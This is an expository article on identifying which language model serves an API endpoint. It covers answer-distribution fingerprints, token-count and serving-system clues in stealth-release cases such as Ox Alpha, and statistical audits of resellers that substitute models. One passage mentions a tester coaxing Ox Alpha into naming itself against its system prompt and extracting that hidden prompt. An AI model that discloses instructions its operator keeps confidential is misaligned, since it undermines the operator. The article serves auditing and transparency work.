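One unusual answer can be stronger evidence than several common ones. Suppose the models were asked to name a smell, and model X gave "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) in six of its eight library answers, while model Y never did. If the endpoint returns "petrichor", the likelihood ratio is 6.1 / 0.1, or 61 in favour of X over Y. If it returns "lavender", which X gave once and Y gave four times, the ratio is 4.1 / 1.1, or about 4 in favour of Y.

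Parikh identified the exact model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time using one answer to each of 40 random questions, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Accuracy was 54.5% with 10 questions, 78.2% with 20, and 98.4% with all 96. He also compared scoring methods on questions that every model had answered eight times, again using one answer to each of 40 questions. The likelihood score was right 92% of the time and Jensen–Shannon divergence 65%. The divergence was less accurate because of the small-sample problem in the example above.

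Parikh identified a model's family with 96% accuracy from 40 answers, using a library that included the model itself. Bruckner left the model out of the library and had to identify its family from related models, with 59.5% accuracy. Bruckner's result is the better guide for an unfamiliar model.

The fingerprints also seem to last. Parikh retested 14 models several weeks to three months later, and their favourite answers matched on 89% of questions. In a blind test on another host, he identified all ten models using all the questions, and eight using only the best 20. Ten models is a small sample, and the library may have included some answers from that host.

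### Sequences of random choices

Another way to save queries is to ask for many choices in one reply. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked each of 51 models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen "by first instinct" and without tools. Their classifier uses how often each number appears and patterns such as typical jumps and repeats. A second network processes the numbers in order.

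Accuracy at naming the right model was 92.7% from one reply and 96.1% from two. Using only the first 32 numbers cut accuracy to 50.3%. Most errors were between related models, and the family was right 97.6% of the time. Reading the numbers in order added little, since a simple network using only the summary statistics reached 91.3%.

These results cover recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but should be read with some caution. Meng and colleagues collected answers through several interfaces without controlling the system prompts or settings. If one model's answers came mainly through one interface, the classifier may have learned some of that interface's effects. Many models also had only about ten test replies each.

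*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, uses shorter requests, such as a coin flip, a digit or a string of bits. Its classifier also uses the reply's format, such as whether it contains spaces or has the requested length. Parikh reports that the classifier is 90% accurate among 45 models after 16 queries.

FLIPS, the method by Richardeau and colleagues, prompts a model to write 500 symbols drawn at random from two options, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun". It then calculates 57 statistics for each reply. Many come from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and others measure patterns such as how often the model switches symbols or what it tends to write after two identical symbols.

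Richardeau and colleagues also looked at why this works. If a model were choosing at random, it would give both symbols about the same probability at every step. For most pairs, the two probabilities were within a factor of two at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps the model strongly favoured one symbol, so the sequence mostly reflects the model and its settings rather than the random draw.

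The 77% accuracy reported earlier took 32 queries. Accuracy was 60% with eight queries and 83% with 64. LLMmap, retrained for the same task, reached at most 33%, partly because Pasquini and colleagues built it to ignore differences in configuration.

The first version of the FLIPS paper reported a much higher figure, 96.2% with eight queries, and Parikh still cites 96%. An error inflated that result. Some of the randomness tests fail on some sequences, and the original software filled each gap with an average for that configuration, calculated before it separated the training data from the test data. The same filler value then appeared in both, so the classifier could use it to recognise the configuration. Without this error, the original method scored 24.6%. The current figures come from a corrected and improved version.

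### Questions that fit the service

AdaptPrint avoids off-topic refusals by having another language model write questions that suit the service, such as a comparison of two products for a shopping assistant. It then compares the service with each candidate in three ways:

- It sends the same question to both and compares the answers.
- It gives the candidate the first part of the service's answer and checks whether the candidate continues it in the same way.
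- It asks both a follow-up question, with the service's first answer as context.

The last two steps reduce the effect of the hidden system prompt, because the candidate starts from text that the prompt has already shaped. Li and colleagues score each pair of replies for similar meaning and shared phrases, then add up the scores.

A single starting question identified the right model 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the question, and three together gave the 80.6% reported earlier. Three questions require six queries to the service and 15 to each candidate, at a total cost of about four cents. The comparison can fail when a model gives unusually long answers, because the score penalises extra text. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 accounted for many of the errors for this reason.

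The filter that had rejected most of LLMmap's questions as off-topic rejected only three of AdaptPrint's 54.

| Source | What the tester asks for | Queries to the target | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Questions about identity, refusals and ethics | 8 | 42 versions | 95.3% |
| Parikh | One-word answers | 40 | 94 models | 92.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | 294 whole numbers | 1 | 51 models | 92.7% |
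| Richardeau and colleagues | Random sequences of two symbols | 32 | 237 configurations | 77% |
| Li and colleagues | Questions that suit the service | 6 | 27 models | 80.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | 10 | 25 models | 99.0% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the candidates and conditions differ so much. LLMmap's drop from 95% to 37% in Li and colleagues' test shows how much the conditions matter. One-word answers suit a bare endpoint that accepts any question, because they use few tokens and a person can check the evidence by reading it. AdaptPrint's test is more relevant to a finished product with a long system prompt.

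### System prompts, temperature and reasoning

Even a short system prompt can change one-word answers. Parikh tested 14 models and found that identification accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and by 9 to 16 points with a persona, "You are Ava, a friendly assistant". Asking more questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. With four answers to each of 31 questions, he still identified 94% of models under the first prompt and 91% under the second.

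For FLIPS, the system prompt is part of what the tester wants to identify, and some prompts are easier to recognise than others. When the prompt was one known to make models more harmful, Richardeau and colleagues identified the configuration 86% of the time. They did so 57% of the time when the prompt gave the model a conservative persona, and 55% of the time when the same prompt gave it a liberal one.

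Raising the temperature can make identification harder. FLIPS identified 97.7% of configurations at temperature 0.4 but only 71.5% at 1.0. With one-word answers, though, a very low temperature removes information. At temperature 0, Bruckner got the same answer every time in about 90% of cells from a given provider, so repeating the question reveals a model's most likely answer but not how often it would give the others. AdaptPrint remained effective at all six combinations of temperature and top-p that Li and colleagues tried, but they tested only 12 pairings of model and service.

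Bruckner and Parikh both built their libraries at temperature 1. If the target runs at a different temperature, the tester should build a library at that temperature if possible. If the tester doesn't know the temperature, or the provider ignores the requested one, the published error rates are only a rough guide.

Reasoning is a bigger complication for current models. Unlike Bruckner, Parikh didn't exclude models that always reason, and his 94 models include Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. He kept each model's default reasoning setting, but the same weights can answer differently with reasoning switched off. Kimi K2.5 without reasoning looked more like the older Kimi K2 than like its own library entry. A library with entries for both settings would avoid that mistake.

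Models missing from the library are a problem here too. Parikh hasn't tested a way to recognise them. AdaptPrint doesn't name a model when its two best candidates score almost the same. Pasquini and colleagues trained a separate classifier to spot unknown models, and its accuracy was about 82%.

### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

The simplest question is "What model are you?", but the answer is often vague or wrong. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models this question, only 8.0% of replies named the exact model, and 35.6% were wrong.

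When asked for its name, a model can only draw on its training and its system prompt. Distillation can teach it to repeat another model's statements, such as "I am ChatGPT". Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B mentioned DeepMind. Only one of the models they tested correctly gave its exact version. An operator can also put any name in the system prompt, so a correct-sounding answer may just repeat the label the tester was trying to check.

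Models have become better at naming their own family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model. Similarly, when frontier models identify the source of other models' texts, the lab is much easier to get right than the version.

A model's wrong answer about its identity can still help to identify it if the answer is consistent. Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gives Phi, so the mistake helps to tell the two apart. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" the most reliable question of this kind, because system prompts affect the answers less than they affect answers to "What's your name?". The tester has to compare the reply with those of known models, as with any other question.

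Parikh questioned an endpoint that a provider advertised as Llama 4 Maverick. It called itself Gemma 4, a Google model, in two of three replies, while two other providers' copies of Maverick named Llama and Meta every time. Leftovers from training or a misleading system prompt could have explained that result alone. But the endpoint's one-word answers were also closest to Gemma 4's, with Maverick ranking 91st out of 94 in similarity, and its token counts matched Gemma's tokenizer. Parikh concluded that the endpoint was running Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts.

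## Identifying anonymous models from tokenizers and serving systems

AI companies sometimes test a new model in public without saying who made it. They release it under a codename on a platform such as OpenRouter, usually for free, and may claim it days or weeks later. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) lists 20 of these "stealth releases" from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders try to identify the models before the company's announcement, which shows who was right.

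Asking an anonymous model who made it rarely works, because the operator has usually told it not to say. Investigators have instead looked at the service around the model, including the number of tokens it bills for, the settings it accepts and the wording of its error messages.

### How token counts reveal a tokenizer

Providers charge by the token, so an endpoint usually reports how many tokens each prompt contained. Because tokenizers split text differently, these counts help show which one a model uses. In *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), the blogger davedean counted the tokens in the string 123456789012345. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits it into 15 tokens, GLM-4's into 9 and DeepSeek-V3's into 5.

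The reported count includes any hidden system prompt, but a fixed prompt adds the same number of tokens to every count. The table uses davedean's counts for five strings, along with an imaginary endpoint that has GLM-4's tokenizer and a hidden 75-token prompt.

| Text | Endpoint's count | GLM-4 | Difference | DeepSeek-V3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen digits | 84 | 9 | 75 | 5 | 79 |
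| "The quick brown fox…" | 84 | 9 | 75 | 9 | 75 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 78 | 3 | 75 | 3 | 75 |
| A web address | 88 | 13 | 75 | 15 | 73 |
| Three emoji | 84 | 9 | 75 | 8 | 76 |

The difference from GLM-4 is always 75, as expected if the tokenizers match, while the difference from DeepSeek-V3 varies with the text. But the DeepSeek-V3 difference is also 75 for the English and Russian phrases, so a tester who tried only those would have wrongly concluded that its tokenizer matched.

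Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, turns this comparison into a score:

s = (1/n) Σ 1[dᵢ = m]

Here dᵢ is the difference in token counts for text i, m is the most common difference, and n is the number of texts. The bracket is 1 if dᵢ equals m and 0 otherwise. In the table, GLM-4 scores 1 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.4.

Chen compared pairs of endpoints using 30 texts. A threshold of 0.725 correctly sorted all 12 pairs as same-family or different-family. Chen then tested the same threshold on 12 new pairs. Only six gave usable results, because some providers limited or blocked the requests and Gemini's responses often lacked token counts. Four of the six were same-family pairs, and the test missed two of them, including a pair of Qwen 3.8 models. It made no false matches, but only two of the usable pairs were from different families.

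A mismatch in token counts doesn't rule out a shared family, since models in one family can have different tokenizers or wrap the user's message differently. A close match over many varied texts is good evidence of a shared tokenizer, provided nobody has altered the counts, as a company that resells access could.

### The clues to Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and could take in about a million tokens at once. Its system prompt told it to give only its codename, but DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes getting it to call itself GLM.

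Testers compared token counts within a day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), reported that one tester ran 11 token tests on ten models. Ox Alpha matched GLM on all 11, and no other company's model matched it on more than four. In a test using numbers, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens, while DeepSeek used 98.

The developer Ben Davis compared Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3, a text-only model that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had released six days before Ox Alpha appeared. As 李 reported in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* (2026), Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on all 25 of Davis's prompts. A hidden system prompt would explain the difference, and the one DEJAN extracted is about the right length, at 56 words.

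Xi found the same difference of 75 with a set of 20 texts that included long passages in English and Chinese. Three models from other labs, including Kimi K3, had also looked like matches on three short prompts, but their differences varied by 6 to 9 tokens over the full set, which ruled them out. GLM-5.2 matched as well as GLM-5.3 did, so token counts couldn't show which version Ox Alpha was closer to.

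Davis thought the way Ox Alpha processed video was the strongest evidence. He found that it used the same number of tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, a Zhipu model that accepts video, for each of four clips. The number depended on a clip's length and resolution but not on its frame rate. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Zhipu's own GLM-4.6V counted video tokens differently, so the match pointed to particular Zhipu models rather than to the company's models in general.

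Other clues came from the serving system. OpenRouter publishes the settings that each endpoint accepts. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.3 had switched to an unusually restricted set of settings two days before Ox Alpha appeared with almost the same set. Xi found that six of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue had Ox Alpha's limits on input and output length.

A developer known as unclecode built a tool that sends nine probes to an endpoint. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six, including all four that measured token counts. No other lab's best candidate matched on more than two of those four. In the tool's documentation, unclecode warned that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a lab can run different models on the same system.

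The evidence from error messages is second-hand. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises a comparison that Turner compiled from other people's tests, in which Ox Alpha returned error messages byte-for-byte identical to GLM-5.3's, including the internal codes 1210 and 1214. Turner did not rerun the tests, and Tabbit could not recheck the original post.

Ox Alpha's writing style added little evidence about its identity. Davis counted about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters in its replies, close to the rate for GLM and Qwen models, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none.

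### Rival candidates and the answer

Xiaomi was the main rival candidate, but the evidence against it was stronger than the evidence for it. Xiaomi had already tested one model anonymously on OpenRouter, and 凤凰网 mentioned reports that a tokenizer error in Ox Alpha fitted MiMo v2.5. However, MiMo v2.5 counts video differently from Ox Alpha and accepts audio, which Ox Alpha rejected. In the comparison Turner compiled, MiMo's token counts matched Ox Alpha's on 18 of 50 strings, while GLM-5.3's matched on all 50.

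Some testers reached a different answer from the same kind of evidence. They thought Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, which shifted guesses towards Microsoft, according to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026) quotes the analyst Andrew Curran as finding people "less sure of anything" than the night before.

These testers may have relied too much on strings that most tokenizers split the same way. In davedean's tests, the tokenizers of GLM-4, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 gave identical token counts for "Hello, world!", the "quick brown fox" sentence and a short Python function.

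Late on 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was its new model GLM-5.3-Flash, as Yicai Global reported in *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). The company had run the service itself on Chinese-made chips. It also published the weights, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) confirms, so anyone can now check the tokenizer directly.

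### What each clue could show

Davis said he was 99% sure that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5 series, and he was right. But the clues supported quite different conclusions.

| Clue | What a match can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Shared tokenizer, and probably the same family | Another company built on a GLM model or reused its tokenizer |
| Video-token costs | Shared video processing, and probably a related group of models | Another company reused the same component |
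| Error messages | Shared serving software, and possibly the same operator | Another operator uses the same software |
| Accepted settings and length limits | Similar deployment, and possibly a related version | Unrelated models often have the same limits |
| Emoji and other style | Weak evidence of family | Distillation or the system prompt |

Much of the evidence for GLM came from a single clue, the tokenizer. Tests with 11 strings, 25 prompts and 50 strings all showed that Ox Alpha shared GLM's tokenizer. Repeating the measurement made a coincidence less likely, but it couldn't show whether Zhipu or another company had trained the model, because Zhipu's tokenizers are public. Palmyra X5 also shows that a company can sell a model under its own name when the weights appear to be someone else's. The video costs and error messages were more useful here because they came from other parts of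 the system.

GLM-5.3-Flash wasn't public yet, so comparisons with public models couldn't have identified the exact model. Xi's 23 August analysis of the advertised settings came closest, pointing to the GLM-5.3 line but not predicting a Flash version.

Davis also guessed that Ox Alpha was about as large as GLM-5V-Turbo, with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, because the two models generated text at nearly the same speed. But Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Speed depends on hardware and software as well as size, so it is poor evidence of a model's size or identity.

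GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 also show that two models can have the same tokenizer but different weights. Chen found that their token counts matched perfectly, with a score of 1. But Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* (2026) describes a model less than half the size of GLM-5.2, with a different arrangement of attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another.

Advertised settings can also change between a preview and the final release. Ox Alpha's maximum input was 1,048,576 tokens, but Xi gives 1,310,720 for the released model. An investigator who compared the old listing with the new one might wrongly rule out a match. Xi therefore recommends using archived copies of the platform's pages from the time of the release.

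Outages can also reveal shared infrastructure. Before Z.ai's announcement, several imitation websites offered chats with Ox Alpha. They went down when the free service did, and the security company Netcraft took this as evidence that they were passing users' messages to the original model instead of running one themselves.

### Pony Alpha and Hunter Alpha

Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. Apidog's *What Is Pony Alpha?* discusses two candidates, DeepSeek and GLM-5, which Zhipu had not yet released. davedean tested 17 strings on Pony Alpha and subtracted the hidden prompt's tokens from the counts. The resulting token counts matched those of GLM-4's tokenizer on 16 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each.

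The most useful strings were control markers, which a model's software uses to structure a conversation. A tokenizer usually has a single token for each of its own markers but splits another model's markers into pieces. A pair of GLM markers took two tokens on Pony Alpha and on GLM-4, but six to eight on the other three tokenizers. Only the string of three emoji didn't match GLM-4, because it used seven tokens instead of nine. The blogger inferred that the tokenizer had been updated and that Pony Alpha was therefore a new GLM model, but the mismatch could equally have been evidence against GLM.

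Token counts had narrowed Pony Alpha's identity to GLM's tokenizer family. Reports that Zhipu was about to release GLM-5 led davedean to guess that model. Zhipu confirmed the guess five days after Pony Alpha appeared.

Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March, and many people thought it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Reuters, in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026), described the evidence:

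- The model called itself Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave.
- Its advertised size of a trillion parameters and its million-token input limit fitted rumours about V4.
- Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the way it reasoned was probably the strongest signal, because reasoning style is hard to disguise.

These clues pointed to the wrong company. TechCentral and The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported that on 18 March, Xiaomi's MiMo team said Hunter Alpha was an early test version of MiMo-V2-Pro. Many labs could have built a Chinese model with those specifications. The reasoning style may really have resembled DeepSeek's, since a former DeepSeek researcher runs the MiMo team, but models can also pick up a style through distillation.

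Before the announcement, Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because its token-related behaviour and apparent architecture differed from those of DeepSeek's models. This evidence correctly counted against the most popular guess but did not identify Xiaomi as the developer.

Five months after the announcement, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still repeated the mistaken guess that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4's debut, and cited it as a reason to suspect that DeepSeek made Ox Alpha.

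### Why these cases give no error rate

Token counts pointed toward the correct answer in all three cases, at least for the testers who used a wide range of strings. But three cases are too few to measure how often the method fails, and people choose which cases to write about after the answer is known. Few go back to write about a wrong guess. These accounts also leave out models that nobody has claimed, such as one of the 20 in Xi's list, which had been anonymous for more than eight months.

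Xi also checked ten past releases, and the advertised settings of seven exactly matched those of the model later named. But Xi already knew the answers and didn't have to pick the right model from a list. For three other anonymous models, the method gave only a tentative answer or no answer.

To measure an error rate, investigators would need to record every guess before the answer came out, including guesses about models that nobody had claimed. Xi suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of each prediction, a short code that commits the investigator to an answer without revealing it. Xi's Ox Alpha analysis relies on dated measurement files, which Xi concedes are weaker evidence because the investigator controls the clock that dates them.

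## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it claims

Checking a seller's claim about its model is a case of verification, like Parikh's check of the endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick. A seller can save money by serving a cheaper model, or a quantized copy of the advertised one, without saying so. It can also change the output by accident, for example through a bug in the serving software.

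### Comparing two sets of replies

Two genuine copies of a model often produce different texts, even at temperature 0. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and never got an exact match. A tester therefore has to compare distributions of replies, except in tests that replay the provider's random seed.

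Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The test starts from a null hypothesis, which is that the endpoint is honest:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test

Here P is the reference model's distribution of replies y, and Q is the endpoint's. The tester sends the same prompts to both, with the same settings, and measures the difference between the two sets of replies as a single number. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. At that level, an honest endpoint should fail the test about 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis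 when P and Q differ.

Gao and colleagues measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

E means the average, y and y′ are two reference replies to the same prompt, and z and z′ are two endpoint replies to it. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two replies are. The one that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which both replies have the same token:

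k(y, z) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = zᵢ]

The MMD is large when replies are more similar to others in their own set than to replies in the other set. Suppose the prompt is "Describe the sky", and each word counts as one token.

| Reference model | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| blue and clear | grey and cloudy |
| blue and bright | grey and wet |
| blue with clouds | grey with clouds |

The first two reference replies match at two positions, and each matches the third at one, so the three pairs average 4/3 matches. The three pairs of endpoint replies also average 4/3. The nine pairs that take one reply from each set have six matching positions in total, an average of 2/3. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33.

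The tester can use a permutation test to find out whether 1.33 is unusually large. If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the replies was equally likely. Six replies can form two groups of three in ten ways. The real division gives 1.33, four others give 0.78, and the remaining five give −0.89. Only one of the ten divisions gives a value as large as 1.33, so p = 0.10. With three replies from each side, the p-value can never be lower than that, so this sample is too small to reject the hypothesis of a shared distribution at the 0.05 level.

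Gao and colleagues typically used 25 prompts with about ten replies to each. In most experiments they estimated p-values by drawing extra samples from the reference model, but estimating them by permutation showed the same trends.

### The first audit and the differences it could miss

Their test detected quantized and watermarked copies of five open models with a median power of 77.4%. It also distinguished almost every pair among 13 models with 100% power, but power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

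In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They accepted weights at either full or 16-bit precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

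A failed test shows that the output differs from the reference, but it doesn't show why. Quantization, a watermark, further training or an incorrect temperature can each cause a failure.

The median power also hides big differences between models. The table shows how often the test caught quantized copies.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
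| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test wrongly rejects unmodified models about 5% of the time, so 6% and 8% are hardly better than chance. Cai and colleagues confirmed the weakness in 2025, finding that the test's power stayed below 20% on smaller quantized models and was usually near 5%. It did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy. Text classifiers did no better; they were about 50% accurate at telling original models from 8-bit copies.

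Some of these misses may matter little to the customer. Cai and colleagues found that Gemma-2 9B scored 71.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both with and without 8-bit quantization. A customer who needs the exact model for research may still care.

### One reply per prompt

The MMD test needs several replies to each prompt, which costs money and makes the audit easy for a provider to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor sends each prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to their own copy of the model, then checks where the endpoint's reply ranks among the 100.

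To rank replies, they need a score. For each token in a reply, they look up its place in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so a reply made up entirely of first choices scores 0. The endpoint's reply then gets a percentile:

r = (L + U × T) / m

L is the number of reference replies with lower scores, T is the number with the same score, and m is the number of reference replies. U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

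If the endpoint runs the reference model, its replies are no more likely to land at one percentile than another. Over many prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues check this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the n sorted percentiles with evenly spaced values:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of about 0.02. Percentiles of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61, because the endpoint consistently returns less likely tokens than the reference model does.

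With 100 calls to the endpoint, the rank test can cover 100 different prompts, while the MMD test it was compared with covered ten prompts with ten replies each. Zhu and colleagues could use ordinary user questions, which don't look like an audit. They varied the share of replies that came from a substitute model and averaged the statistical power over all shares. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B, the average was 0.39 with the rank test and 0.21 with MMD. For Llama-3.2 3B, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

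The tester must run the reference model and read its token probabilities, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

### Honest endpoints that fail

Zhu and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service. The MMD test rejected it in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. The MMD test's Hamming kernel compares replies position by position, so one missing character shifts everything after it. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

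Differences in default settings are harder to undo. Honest providers choose their own default temperature, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that both tests compare an endpoint with one reference configuration, so an honest provider's change of settings looks like a model substitution.

Raising a test's threshold until it tolerates every reasonable configuration can make the test useless. *API-TAIL* (2026) raised the thresholds this way for versions of the MMD and rank tests. When a substitute model then answered 10% of 200 requests, neither test ever detected it.

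API-TAIL's own method relies on a difference between changed settings, which tend to affect every reply, and occasional substitution, which affects only some. For each reply, it calculates how improbable the reply is under the claimed model, measured in standard deviations from that model's typical replies. It then picks the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks typical, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations away. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 endpoints treated as honest. That label was based on the endpoints' documentation and a short check of their settings, because outsiders could not inspect the weights. The method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never caught it in one of the other settings, where the substitute was an earlier Qwen release of the same size.

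API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights. For closed models, the customer can use the developer's official service as the reference, as Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and test whether the answers have the same distribution as those from the official service. Across all 240 pairings of 16 models, the average p-value for a substitute was about 0.005 or lower. For the four models whose costs were reported, each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents for the reference answers. But the test also rejected some models after only minor configuration changes, so a rejection is a good reason to question the seller but not enough to accuse it of swapping the model.

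### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits "shadow APIs". These services resell closed models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts, including in regions where the developers don't offer them, and don't document where they send requests.

To find shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with public code from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used a language-model API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with each new address they found. This search led them to 17 services, which 187 papers had used. They chose three for close testing because these were popular and open to the public, and offered all the models of interest. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints.

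Zhang and colleagues counted a result as evidence of substitution only if LLMmap, the eight-question method, matched the endpoint to a specific other model. This happened for 11 of the 24 endpoints. Three more matched the model they claimed to serve, but at an unusually large distance. The study counted worse accuracy, erratic response times or a failed MMD test only as inconsistency.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Service |
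|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |

The first three rows look like cheap models sold as expensive ones. The last two are more likely to be errors in LLMmap's identification or the seller's routing, because a dishonest seller has nothing to gain from serving GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini.

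Even the GPT-5 matches are doubtful. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a much larger drop from a 9-billion-parameter model, and suggest that a substitute can score close to the official model on standard tests. The endpoints may also have run a model missing from LLMmap's library, with GLM-4-9B merely the nearest entry.

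Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three not. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. With a 3% false-alarm rate, LLMmap should flag about one honest endpoint in 24, so chance errors can't explain 11 flags. The real false-alarm rate may be higher, because LLMmap did far worse when Li and colleagues tested it on services with long system prompts, and resellers may add prompts of their own.

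The MMD test gives some independent support. It rejected 40 of the 66 combinations of service, model and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues tried, including most of the DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5 combinations.

An endpoint can also pass an identity check but perform much worse than the official service. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but Gemini's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% on each, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

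Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for endpoints sold under one name whose fingerprint matches another model, but they say the term doesn't establish intent. A fingerprint match is probabilistic, and they couldn't see where the services sent requests. A reseller could have misconfigured its software or bought access from a supplier that misled it. They also didn't ask the resellers for an explanation, because contact could have prompted them to change their endpoints. The findings cover three services over a few months in late 2025, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend them to the other 14 services.

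### How a conversation changes the fingerprint

Most audits use fresh conversations, but real use often involves long ones. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied a reseller that serves the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one after that. The client resends the whole conversation with each new message, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the switch cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

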